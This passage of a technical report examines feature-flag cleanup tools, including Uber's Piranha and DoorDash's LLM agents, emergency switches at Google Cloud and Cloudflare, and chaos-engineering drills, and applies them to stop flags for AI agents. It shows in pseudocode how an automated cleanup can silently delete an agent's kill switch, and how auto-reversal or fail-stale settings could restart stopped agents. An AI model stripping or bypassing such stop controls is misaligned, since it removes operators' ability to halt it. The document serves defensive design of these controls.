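Remove the condition:
    return x + 1
    return 2

Delete the line that can no longer run:
    return x + 1
```

Piranha also deletes the flag's definition and any test that sets the flag to the other value. It sends the edits as a proposed change to the flag's author, who can accept it, edit it, or reject it and mark the flag as still in use. Another program reminds authors who do not respond.

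Uber's engineers reported at a software engineering conference in 2020 that Piranha had generated changes for 1,381 flags, about 17% of the total, between December 2017 and May 2019. Developers merged 65% of the changes without edits, and more than 85% compiled and passed their tests. Barik and colleagues put the number of flags removed by March 2020 at around two thousand. The removals reduced the apps' code by only 1%, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020).

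Failure rates varied by programming language. InfoQ reports that 99.41% of the changes to Objective-C code, used in iPhone apps, passed automated testing, but only 71.46% of the changes to Java code did. Developers dealt with almost 95% of the Objective-C changes but only about 55% of the Java ones. InfoQ suggests that the Java changes needed more manual work and that limits on iPhone app size gave Objective-C developers an extra reason to delete code, but the figures cannot separate these two explanations.

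Piranha's designers chose not to support flags that held numbers instead of on/off values, because these were rarer and harder to handle. They also decided against a complete analysis of which code could still run, because they doubted it would be worth the effort. Ketkar and colleagues' successor tool works across several languages and ran about 42 times faster than Piranha, with similar accuracy. It deleted 210,000 lines of dead code in three projects at Uber, one of which was flag clean-up.

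### Coding agents take over the clean-up

Several companies now give this work to language models. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes how Google's Gemini model receives the relevant files, the flag's name and its permanent value, then deletes the flag and the code behind it. An older rule-based tool had missed some cases. Gemini edited the main program well but had more trouble with tests, because one test may check several flags and engineers then have to decide which parts to keep.

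The most detailed results come from the delivery company DoorDash. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that DoorDash had over 56,000 flags, 1,659 of them stale in May 2026, and that its engineers created about 2,300 new flags each month. The paper estimates that removing a flag by hand takes an engineer one or two hours. Piranha did not suit DoorDash's code, where a flag's name, the function that reads it and the decision that depends on it usually sit in different files.

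DoorDash's system has two stages. One agent looks up the flag's live setting, finds the code that uses the flag and proposes a permanent value, which an engineer confirms. A second agent then edits a separate copy of the code, runs the tests and submits the change for review. The live setting matters because the default in the code may differ from the value customers get. A tool that read only the code could make the wrong behaviour permanent.

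Chandratre and Datar examined the 50 most recent removals. Engineers accepted 31 changes as submitted and 14 after minor revision, while five needed substantial repair by hand. On average, a removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79 in model fees. At that rate, clearing all 1,659 flags would cost about $8,000, not counting engineers' review time.

In the five failures, the agent had removed most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a long chain of function calls. The account of the 14 revisions is inconsistent. In their summary, Chandratre and Datar attribute eight to incomplete removal of dead code, but in their breakdown by difficulty, they attribute six of those eight to incorrect test changes. They observed no bugs from the 50 changes, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of harmful changes could still be as high as about 6%, or roughly 100 harmful changes across the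 whole backlog.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, reports that in a smaller trial, eight of nine changes needed no input from an engineer. The ninth went wrong because the tests did not cover the logic that the agent removed. Tests are especially likely to miss the logic around a stop flag.

### A clean-up tool can delete a working kill switch

Clean-up tools judge whether a flag is stale mainly by its history, and an unused stop flag's history looks like a stale flag's. GrowthBook, which sells flag-management software, acknowledges in *Stale Feature Flag Detection* that its rule catches kill switches kept for supplier outages. The three rules below would all pick out a stop flag that has stayed at "running" for a year.

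| Company | When it treats a flag as stale | What can save a kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | The flag has one value for everybody, and nobody has modified it for a set period, such as eight weeks | The author rejects the deletion and marks the flag as in use |
| DoorDash | Nobody has modified the flag for 90 days, the code still refers to it, and it is not archived or retired | Somebody has put it on an exclusion list, or an engineer objects when checking the proposed value |
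| GrowthBook | Nobody has updated the flag for two weeks, and every user gets the same value | A user dismisses the alert by hand |

If nobody intervenes, the rewriting works exactly as designed. Take an agent that checks its stop flag before every action:

```
Before:
    action = model.propose_next_action(task, history)
    if flags.read("agent_may_run") is not true:
        cancel_queued_actions()
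        end_session_and_exit()
    result = tools.carry_out(action)

After fixing the flag at true:
    action = model.propose_next_action(task, history)
    result = tools.carry_out(action)
```

The agent still does its normal work, so no customer complains. Tests don't catch the removal either, because Piranha and DoorDash's agents delete the tests for the flag position that the program can no longer take. DoorDash requires tests to cover 95% of the changed lines, but no test can cover a deleted branch. If somebody merges the change and forgets to remove the flag from the dashboard, operators will still see a switch that does nothing when they move it.

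Barik and colleagues knew of this risk and named kill switches as a reason a fully launched flag might still be in use. They describe no case in which Piranha deleted a kill switch. Preventing such a deletion depends on the flag's author, who may have left the company or may approve the change out of habit after many harmless ones.

Chandratre and Datar propose letting some deletions skip the engineer's check of the permanent value. An on/off flag could qualify if it has reached all users and its default in the code matches its live value. A fail-safe stop flag would not qualify, because its default is "stopped" while its live value is "running". A stop flag that lets the agent run by default could qualify, unless somebody had put it on the exclusion list. An engineer would still review the finished code, but that would leave only one chance to notice a mistaken deletion instead of two.

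A clean-up tool can also help protect a kill switch, because it already searches the code for every place that reads a flag. If it finds none for a stop flag, the switch certainly does not work. Even if the program does read the flag, the switch may still fail to stop work already in progress.

### Expiry dates for release flags, test dates for stop flags

Slack makes developers name a removal date when they create a flag and alerts them if they miss it, according to *Software Development with Feature Toggles*. Kubernetes developers write the owner and the version due for removal next to a flag's definition. Tërnava gives the example of a flag that reached its final form in version 1.33 and was due to be removed in 1.36. Yet additions still outnumber removals in Kubernetes by about 35%, so a written date is not enough. Uber and DoorDash go further by preparing the deletion for the developer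 to review.

The same expiry date would be dangerous for a stop flag, so companies have usually made exceptions. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, keeps a list of flags that never expire, and DoorDash has its exclusion list. These lists prevent deletion but also end the reminders, so a forgotten release flag or a broken kill switch can stay on one for years without anybody looking at it.

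A better arrangement would keep stop flags in the reminder system and change what the reminder asks for. The date on a stop flag's record would be the date of its last full test, and the tool would ask for a new test when that date became too old. No company described here has published results for such a scheme, but it would need little new software, because flag tools already track dates and send alerts. The two kinds of record would differ as follows:

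| | Release flag | Stop flag |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the record | When to remove it | When somebody last tested it fully |
| Owner | The team launching the feature | The team that would have to stop the agent |
| When the date is too old | The tool prepares a deletion | The tool asks the owner to run a test |
| When the owner has left | Another team reviews the deletion | The company appoints a new owner and keeps the flag |

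The owner should be a team because, as Uber found, individual authors leave. The flag's type should be visible wherever engineers or coding agents encounter it. An instruction file for coding agents on skills.cat recommends, without giving evidence, putting both the type and the owner in the flag's name. Including the type seems right for a stop flag, because a prefix such as `stop_` would warn a person or an agent reading the code, and the type should never change. The owner seems better kept in the flag's record, because owners change and renaming a flag means editing every program that reads it.

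The same file advises creating a new flag when the purpose changes. Knight's accident, in which a reused flag started old code, is reason enough to make that a rule for every type of flag. Reusing a name is unsafe even after the old code has been deleted. Uber's apps fetch their flag settings when they start, and a phone without the latest update may still have the code that Piranha removed from the current version. If Uber gave the old name a new meaning, that phone could run the old feature. A new name is easy to create, so a company can permanently retire each name when it deletes the flag.

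## Google Cloud and Cloudflare, 2025: two emergency switches in use

Searching the code can confirm that a program reads its stop flag, but engineers learn what the flag does to a live system only by changing it. In 2025, engineers at Google and Cloudflare each used an emergency switch on a worldwide system. Google's switch worked, but it took about 40 minutes to reach every region. Cloudflare's took about a minute and turned off its target, but it also brought down websites that account for about 28% of the company's web traffic. Neither switch controlled an AI agent, but both companies published timelines that show how long each step took.

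### Google's red button

Google Cloud rents out computing and storage, which customers' programs use by sending requests. A program named Service Control checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database, but Google copies quota policies to all the databases almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide. This arrangement failed on June 12, 2025. Google's full incident report explains how, and Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces that report for Ventrata's customers.

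Two weeks earlier, on May 29, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers released the code region by region to catch faults early. But the new check ran only when a certain kind of policy called for it, and nobody entered such a policy, so the faulty code never ran during the release. The engineers had included a "red button" to turn the check off, but they had not put the check behind a feature flag or written code to handle bad data.

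At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the database, and Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds. The new check tried to use a value that did not exist, an error known as a null pointer, and Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

| Time since the start | Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
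| 0 | 10:49 | Google's official start of the incident |
| Within 2 minutes | About 10:51 | Engineers were working on it |
| Within 10 minutes | About 10:59 | They had found the cause and begun preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | About 11:14 | The red button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | About 11:29 | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions began to recover |
| 57 minutes | 11:46 | Google posted its first public notice |
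| 1 hour 59 minutes | 12:48 | Every region except us-central1 was working |
| 3 hours | 13:49 | Google's official end of the incident |
| 7 hours 29 minutes | 18:18 | The last affected product recovered |

The exact clock times come from the short report by Google (2025) and from the status updates collected in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). The approximate times are the official start time plus the minutes given in the full report. Google says that us-central1, one of its "larger regions", took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, but it is unclear when that period began. Recovery would have ended at 13:29 if counted from the start of the incident, or at 14:09 if counted from the end of the red button's rollout, and the official end falls between the two.

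Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, whereas Knight's staff spent most of their 45 minutes looking for theirs. The Google team then took about 15 minutes to prepare the red button and up to 15 more to roll it out. The bad policy had spread just as widely in seconds. Google does not explain why preparing the button took so long, or say whether anyone had tried it before. A timed drill between May 29 and June 12 would have exposed the delay. It might still have missed the bug, because a correctly filled-in test policy would have run the new check without crashing it.

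Google believes that a feature flag would have caught the fault in staging, its pre-release test environment. The check would have been off at first, and engineers would have turned it on one region and one project at a time, beginning with Google's own projects. This would have helped only if a policy with blank fields had arrived while the flag was still off in most places. If the first one had arrived after the flag was on everywhere, Service Control would still have crashed worldwide. Handling the missing value properly would have prevented the crash whenever the policy arrived, and copying policies gradually would have limited it. Google promised to do both, and to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

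### The rush when services restart

The red button removed the cause of the crashes, but in the larger regions many copies of Service Control then restarted at the same time and overloaded the database they were all trying to read. Google calls this a herd effect. Its engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some of the traffic to other databases.

The usual protection is randomised exponential backoff, which Service Control lacked. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 copies restart together and the database can answer 100 requests a second. If every copy that fails tries again one second later, the database keeps receiving close to ten times what it can handle, and it may answer fewer than 100 because rejecting requests also uses capacity. With backoff, each copy waits a random time within a window that doubles after every failure, from 1 second to 2, 4, 8 and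 16. Once the window reaches 16 seconds, even if all 1,000 copies were still waiting, they would send only about 60 requests a second.

Cloudflare had a similar problem after an outage. According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the company's dashboard soon after engineers fixed the original fault, and reduced its availability for about 50 minutes. A company that stops several thousand agents and then lets them all resume at once could overload its own mail server or database in the same way. A drill that ends when the last agent stops would not reveal this risk.

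The outage also took down the system Google uses to tell customers about outages, so the first notice came almost an hour late. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. A team without monitoring could press a kill switch but would be unable to see whether it had worked.

### Cloudflare's kill switch

Cloudflare's servers stand between websites and their visitors, passing on ordinary requests and blocking attacks. In early December 2025, the company was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. To inspect larger requests, its engineers began raising the amount of each request that the servers hold in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the gradual release, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it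 had no effect on customers, so they decided to turn it off.

Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch designed to disable a misbehaving rule quickly (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had used the switch successfully in several earlier incidents, and the engineers followed its written procedure. The switch sent its setting through Cloudflare's global configuration system, which reaches every server within seconds and has no gradual stages.

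Cloudflare's firewall checks each request against a list of rules. A rule has a filter, which picks out certain requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" tells the server to run a second list of rules. Cloudflare's engineers used an "execute" rule to try out new rules on live traffic before releasing them, and this was the rule they now disabled. In simplified form, the code worked like this:

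```
Evaluate the rule:
    if the kill switch is on for this rule:
        skip the rule
    else if rule.action == "execute":
        run the second list of rules
        rule.execute = a record of where the results are

Collect the results:
    if rule.action == "execute":
        use rule.execute to find the results
```

With the kill switch on, the first part of the code correctly skips the rule, so it never creates the record named `rule.execute`. The second part checks only the rule's action, which is still "execute", so it tries to read the missing record. That is an error in Lua, the programming language used in this part of the system. The error stopped the server from processing the request, and the visitor got an error code instead of the website. Adding a check to the second part that `rule.execute` exists would have prevented the outage.

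Cloudflare sent out the setting at 08:47 UTC, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and by 09:12 all traffic was flowing again. The switch and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, while 21 of the 25 minutes passed between the incident declaration and the reversal.

The outage hit only customers who used an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that relays requests, together with the company's standard set of firewall rules. Almost every request to their sites failed. A newer version of the proxy, written in the programming language Rust, handled the same setting without error. Cloudflare points out that languages with strict rules about data types prevent this kind of mistake. But they don't prevent every related mistake. The November outage involved Rust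 code in the new proxy that used a shortcut that assumes an operation has succeeded and crashes the program if it has not.

### What the earlier uses had tested

Before December 5, Cloudflare's kill switch had a better record than most stop flags will ever have. People had used it in real incidents, on live traffic, and it had worked. "Execute" rules had also been running without trouble. Only the combination was new:

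| Action of the rule | Kill switch off | Kill switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Any other action | Ordinary use | Worked in earlier incidents |
| "Execute" | Ordinary use | First used on December 5, 2025; requests failed |

Cloudflare says the error had been in the code undetected for many years. Each earlier use of the switch was in effect a partial test, and engineers would have learned nothing about "execute" rules from more successful uses on "block" rules. One trial on each kind of action would have found the fault, and Cloudflare's account names only four typical actions. Running those trials on a copy of the system would have been safest and would still have exposed the error, which depended only on the code and the type of rule.

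Agents can differ from each other in the same way. An "execute" rule starts another list of rules, much as one agent may start another and wait for its results. Monthly drills of a stop flag on an agent that works alone don't test what happens when the flag stops an agent halfway through such a handover. Drills need to cover each kind of agent the flag controls, and a count of past successes is of little use without a record of what the switch stopped each time.

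A successful stop can also do damage elsewhere. The kill switch disabled the testing tool, so anyone who checked only the tool would have recorded a pass. A drill should therefore also check that the services around the agent still work while it is stopped.

A power failure at one of Google's British data centres in October 2026 shows how the same gap can open in equipment that people test regularly. According to Google Cloud (2026), the site ran its quarterly load test of the backup generators on October 14, and engineers then disconnected one of the two incoming power lines to repair problems the test had found. On October 20, a cable fault cut the other line. The generators' controller measured voltage on the outside of the disconnected line, which was still live, so it did not send a start signal, and the batteries ran out within minutes. The quarterly test could not have revealed this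 fault, because it prevented the generators from starting only when that line was disconnected, and engineers disconnected it after the test.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), by an engineer who calls himself a huge fan of kill switches, shares Perrow's view that safety features add complexity and with it new ways to fail. After Cloudflare's November outage, for example, Prince listed "more global kill switches" among the repairs, and 17 days later a global kill switch set off the next outage. This is a reason to test such switches and to avoid adding ones that nobody will maintain. It is a weak argument against having them, because without them engineers would have had to disable a misbehaving rule more slowly in each of the earlier incidents.

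### Backup access and the drill of April 7, 2026

Two weeks after the December outage, Cloudflare published *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan that took priority over all its other work. The plan partly explains the 21 minutes between the alert and the reversal. In both outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, and some internal systems were unavailable because they depended on the network that had failed. Cloudflare does not say how much of the 21-minute delay these problems caused.

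Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so if the network fails, staff may be unable to log in to repair it. Customers had the same trouble in November, when Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots stopped working. The dashboard's login page includes that test, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings.

Companies prepare for such situations with break-glass access, an emergency route to a system for when the normal tools or logins are down. Cloudflare had one before the outages, but only a handful of people could use it and it reached few tools. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had finished the repair programme in April and now had backup ways to authorise staff on 18 key services, along with emergency scripts for using them. After exercises in small teams, more than 200 people took part in a drill across the whole engineering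 organisation on April 7. Cloudflare says that automated checks keep the routes working and that the drill gives engineers practice in using them under pressure.

That division of labour makes sense because a program can check every hour that an emergency login is accepted, but it cannot find out whether an engineer woken at three in the morning knows that the login exists. Cloudflare has not published the drill's results, such as how long people took to get in, how many failed at first, or which of the 18 routes needed repair. Its report is good evidence that a large company considered such a drill worth 200 people's time, but it does not show how much the drill improved their performance. The drill also concerned access to tools, and nothing in the report indicates that anyone tried the kill switch on each type of rule.

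An AI agent would have the equivalent of Cloudflare's circular dependency if its stop flag could be changed only through a dashboard whose login, network or chat system the agent can disrupt. People may not notice the dependency until they try to use the flag while the dashboard is down.

### Speed against gradual release

Cloudflare had long released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. At each stage, a program measured the results and restored the old version if they got worse. Configuration changes skipped this process and reached 90% of the servers within seconds. The company valued that speed for responding to attacks, but in both outages a faulty change reached the entire network before anyone could catch it.

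The same speed makes a kill switch useful, because a stop that takes an hour to spread leaves a harmful agent partly running for that hour. But a stop that spreads in a second can also break every server in a second. The better choice depends on how much harm waiting would do. Suppose a group of agents is sending $10,000 a minute in wrong payments, and a gradual stop would spread evenly over 30 minutes. On average half the agents would still be running during that time, at a cost of $150,000. If an instant stop has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million outage, its expected cost is $50,000, so the company should stop the agents at once. This hypothetical example assumes that the gradual stop carries no risk of its own. A gradual stop would have been better for Cloudflare's testing tool, because leaving the tool on for another hour would have done almost no harm.

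Cloudflare reached much the same view in its plan, which says that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Its main fix is Snapstone, a new system that packages a configuration change and releases it in stages, with monitoring and automatic reversal. Teams can use it for data files like the one that caused the November outage and for control flags like the one in December. If Snapstone had handled the December change, it would probably have reversed the setting after only a small part of the network had failed.

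An outage on February 20, 2026, supports the case for gradual changes, though the repair programme itself caused it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new automatic task that was meant to delete internet addresses that customers had asked to have removed. An error in how the task requested the list gave it every customer-owned block of addresses, and it began deleting them one after another. An engineer shut the task down after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, whereas an instant change would have withdrawn them all.

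Restoring the addresses took much longer than stopping the deletions, and the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes. Customers could restore many of the blocks through the dashboard, but Cloudflare's engineers had to restore about 300 manually because the deletions had also removed their settings from the servers. The task was a simple program, not an AI agent, but like many agents it acted on customers' data without anyone approving each step. Cloudflare's tests had covered the steps a customer would take but not the case in which a program made the changes on its own.

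Gradual release also has drawbacks. In November, the faulty data file came from a database that engineers were updating in stages. Every five minutes, the database produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of it did the work, so the network kept failing and recovering. This odd pattern helped persuade the staff that they were under attack. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, writes that staged configuration takes months to build and then slows down every change, so he thinks it is not worthwhile for small companies. A company with two agents on one server couldn't release a stop in stages anyway.

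A staged stop needs less delay to catch a large fault than a small one. *Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, gives an example of a health check from Cloudflare's release system, in which a service passes if fewer than 0.1% of its requests have failed over the past 10 minutes. A large fault would fail this check well before 10 minutes had passed. If 28% of requests to the first group of servers fail, as a change like December's might cause, the 10-minute average passes 0.1% after about two seconds, not counting the time needed to collect the measurements. A fault that affects only 0.2% of requests would take five minutes to show. A company could therefore try a stop on 1% of its servers for 30 seconds before sending it everywhere, which would catch gross faults like Cloudflare's but let subtle ones through.

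Two of Cloudflare's repairs could do harm if a company copied them unchanged for an agent's stop flag. The first, automatic reversal, restores the old setting when work starts to fail. Stopped agents finish no tasks, so the program could treat a successful stop as a fault and start the agents again. A stop has to be judged successful when the agents' actions fall to zero while other services stay normal. The second repair, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", keeps a server on the last good configuration when it cannot read a new one. This is sensible for a firewall, but the last good setting for a stop flag is nearly always "running", so an agent that failed to read the order to stop would carry on.

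It is hard to tell from Cloudflare's own account how far it has resolved the conflict between speed and safety. It largely has for routine changes, and the December change was routine, even though engineers used an emergency tool to make it. But the company says configuration changes no longer spread instantly "in most cases" and doesn't list the exceptions. It also doesn't say whether a kill switch for a rule that is doing real harm now goes through the stages, or who may skip them. Teams still have to choose which settings to bring into Snapstone, and in December nobody thought it was dangerous to turn off the testing tool.

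Outage.Report's *Is Cloudflare down?*, a tracker that relies on users' complaints, showed no further outage by September 3, 2026, but it had also missed the one in February. Surfing Complexity cautions against reading much into two outages in quick succession, because random events cluster. If 12 accidents fell at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month would be about 0.005%. By the same reasoning, a few months without an outage is weak evidence that the repairs worked.

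If Cloudflare has kept an instant route for emergencies, the repairs have made it harder to trust. Engineers used to send every configuration change through it, many times a day, so they would have noticed a failure quickly. Once routine changes go through Snapstone, the instant route will carry only rare urgent stops, and faults can stay hidden until one is needed. Cloudflare would have to run planned tests to find those faults sooner.

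## Game days and chaos engineering at Amazon, Google, Netflix and Facebook

Engineers at large internet companies have been breaking their own systems on purpose since the early 2000s, to find hidden faults before an emergency. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which a team responds to a deliberate or simulated failure. Chaos engineering grew from the same idea but is more like an experiment. Engineers predict how a system will behave, inject a fault and check the prediction. Both methods have exposed emergency procedures that didn't work. Their effect on the harm from real emergencies is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own programmes.

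### Amazon's game days

Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, designed Amazon's GameDay programme. USENIX's *GameDay*, a summary of one of his talks, describes it as large-scale fault injection meant to make critical systems more resilient. Amazon told its staff a few months ahead that they would lose a data centre, but not which one or exactly when. Robbins's team then cut the power to a real building and let its systems fail. For one exercise he wrote a minute-by-minute timetable of a fire, and his team phoned the operations staff with updates while posing as the people who ran the building.

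The long notice made the exercise a poor measure of how ready Amazon was on an ordinary day. But the notice also gave teams time and a reason to fix weak points beforehand, and those repairs may have been more useful than an accurate measurement.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, later published a written procedure, *Game day*, in which the team practises on a copy of the live system. Participants know the date but not what will go wrong, because spotting it is part of the test. Observers record when the team has fixed the problem, and everyone stops the exercise if a real incident begins. Before a script breaks anything, it checks for a label that marks the practice system, and it does not run if the label is missing. This guards against the kind of mix-up between practice and live data that followed Knight Capital's disaster-recovery drill in October 2011.

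### What Google's disaster tests found

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, started Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes how the programme grew. The first tests were safe and some were not very useful, but they got teams to take part. Later exercises ran for several days a year and involved hundreds of people. Google broke live systems and barred managers and experts from helping, to find out whether their colleagues could cope without them.

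In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake by taking down a data centre near its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Some teams tried to move their services onto the workstations at their desks, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters too. Losing the data centre also broke the login system in ways few people had expected, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

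Google had plans for much of this, but several relied on systems or people that the earthquake had made unavailable. Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty, but the setting that would redirect alerts to them depended on a system that was down. A system for tracking approvals moved successfully to another site but was still useless, because everyone who could approve anything or name a replacement approver was in Mountain View. A test of the software alone would have passed. A company with a working stop flag would have the same problem if its only authorised users shared one office.

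Other plans failed because people couldn't find them. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 did so at the next drill, but the line could hold only 40. In a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre needed to buy diesel for the generators without their usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they turned to an employee who was willing to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card.

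A restart can fail as well. Google once turned off a data centre for a test and found that many of its machines did not restart. Engineers took a night and a day to discover that the system that assigns network addresses to the machines had run out of them.

Google lets a team skip a test that its service would certainly fail, because the outage would teach nothing, but it counts the service as having failed. The same rule would suit a stop flag that its owners consider too risky to test.

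### From random shutdowns to controlled experiments

Netflix began with a cruder method, a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down live servers at random. It wrote the program because it had moved from its own data centre to Amazon's cloud, where individual servers were more likely to disappear. John Ciancutti, a Netflix engineer, argued that the best way to avoid failure is to fail constantly (High Scalability, *Netflix*). Chaos Monkey runs during working hours, when people are available to deal with the consequences. According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), Netflix's engineers came to routinely design every service to survive the loss of a server.

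Netflix (2011) also described Chaos Gorilla, which simulates the loss of a whole zone of Amazon's cloud to check that traffic moves to the remaining zones automatically. Traffic failed to do so in an outage the following year, even though Netflix could survive the loss of single servers. SiliconANGLE (2012) quotes Netflix's explanation that a rare fault in the software that spreads traffic across servers kept sending requests to the failed zone. Connections to that zone also hung instead of returning an error.

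Chaos Gorilla may not have been in use by then. Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalls that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he joined the company, so the larger exercises had either lapsed or never become routine. Netflix later ran a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of an entire region of Amazon's cloud. Netflix cannot switch off a region, so it redirects customers to other regions as if one had failed.

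Random shutdowns show whether a system survives, but they don't separate the effect of the shutdown from everything else happening that day. The *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in 2019, therefore sets out a procedure with a control group. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes Netflix's version, a program called ChAP. The paper's example involves the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Viewers should still be able to play videos without it.

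1. **Choose a measure of normal behaviour.** Netflix counts how many videos people successfully start each second. The count rises and falls predictably over a day.
2. **Predict that it will hold.** The engineers predict that people will start just as many videos when bookmarks fail.
3. **Inject the fault for a few users.** ChAP randomly picks 1% of active users for the experimental group and another 1% for the control group. It sends each group to its own small set of servers, two apiece if the full service runs on 180. For the experimental group only, every request to the bookmarks service returns an error.
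4. **Compare the groups.** A statistical program looks for differences in video starts, errors and the load on the servers.
5. **Stop and clean up.** ChAP ends the experiment early if the experimental group does much worse. In either case it removes the fault and the extra servers.

The control group matters because video starts can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a football final on another channel. Its users also go to newly created servers, so a problem with new servers would affect both groups equally. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of an even smaller experiment, with 0.15% of requests in each group for 30 minutes.

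The main targets are fallbacks, the substitute behaviour a program switches to when something it needs has failed. Programmers test the normal path far more often, and a fault in a fallback can go unnoticed until the fallback is needed. Both 2017 papers cite a study of distributed data systems by Yuan and colleagues, which traced 92% of catastrophic failures to mishandled errors. The study is independent evidence that rarely used error-handling code deserves testing, though it doesn't measure the effect of testing.

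One of ChAP's experiments slowed a service by about 900 milliseconds. The calling program had a fixed pool of workers, ten by default at Netflix, each of which waits until its request finishes. If requests normally take 50 milliseconds, ten workers can handle 200 a second, but only about ten a second when each request takes 950 milliseconds. In the real experiment, the pool filled up and the program served the fallback to everybody in the group for a while. The engineers fixed this by shortening the time workers wait for slow requests.

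Netflix first asked each team to run its own experiments, and few did. The central team then wrote Monocle, a program that chooses and runs experiments automatically. Monocle gives each service connection a score:

score = type × traffic × (1 + retries) × links

The type value is 100 for a call with fallback code and 1 for a call without it. The traffic value is 1,000 if at least a tenth of requests use the connection, and it falls in steps to 0 if fewer than one in a thousand do. A call with a fallback, used by 30% of requests, with one retry and one link to another component, would score 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. Monocle only runs experiments with a positive score, so it never runs one on a connection used by fewer than one request in a thousand.

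That ranking makes sense for a video service, where heavily used parts do the most harm when they fail, but it would be a poor way to schedule kill switch tests. The service that revokes an agent's credentials in an emergency might go unused for a year and so score zero, even though lack of use is the reason it needs testing.

### The experiment's own stop control

A chaos experiment needs a working kill switch of its own, because an engineer who wrongly predicts the effect of breaking part of a live system must be able to undo the damage quickly. Netflix also limits the possible harm by running ChAP only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., capping the traffic affected by all experiments together at 5% in a region, and allowing no experiments while engineers are moving traffic out of a failing region.

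The automatic stop was hard to get right. Netflix's ordinary monitoring took about five minutes to produce reliable data, so the team built a separate feed that sends ChAP the counts every second. Keeping the group small also limits the viewing time lost. If videos fail for 1% of users for five minutes, Netflix loses about as many viewing minutes as if they failed for everyone for three seconds.

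It was also hard to decide when to trip the stop. Error counts are low and erratic, and one faulty television that keeps retrying can push them up sharply, so Basiri and colleagues had to raise the stopping threshold substantially. To illustrate the drawback, suppose a healthy group of users produces ten errors a minute on average, with random variation, and a real fault would double this to 20.

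| Errors in one minute that trigger a stop | Chance of a false stop in a healthy 30-minute experiment | Average wait for a stop when errors have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 78% | About 1 minute |
| 25 or more | 0.1% | About 6 minutes |

These figures assume that errors occur independently. Errors at Netflix do not, because its devices retry, so real false alarms would be more common. Even with independent errors, the low threshold would ruin most experiments and the high one would leave customers with a fault for longer. Neither would protect a small minority of customers well. If one viewer in a thousand owns a certain brand of television and videos stop playing on it, total starts fall by only 0.1%.

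Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that engineers couldn't undo as planned. They blocked access to one database out of a hundred to find out which services depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers called off the test at once and tried to restore the permissions, but that failed because nobody had tried the procedure beforehand. They recovered within an hour by restoring access to backup copies of the database, using a method they had already tested. Google now requires people to test rollback procedures thoroughly before they start a test that large.

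A broader stop worked better in a later incident at Google. During a routine test of a program that retires old servers, engineers sent the same shutdown request twice. The second time, the program received an empty list of machines, treated it as "all machines", and began wiping the disks of small server sites around the world. The engineers on duty disabled all of the team's automation without first working out which part was at fault. This also stopped harmless automation, but it did far less harm than letting the wiping continue would have. They had moved traffic elsewhere within an hour, though rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days.

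### Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook had a drill programme on the scale of Google's. In its "storm" exercises, the company took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline to test how its remaining systems would handle the loss. SiliconANGLE (2016) covered the first public use of the name Project Storm. Five years later, an outage tested how much the company had learned from the drills.

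Facebook (2021) explained the outage the next day. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to measure spare capacity on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone instead. Facebook's tool for auditing such commands should have blocked this one, but a bug let it through.

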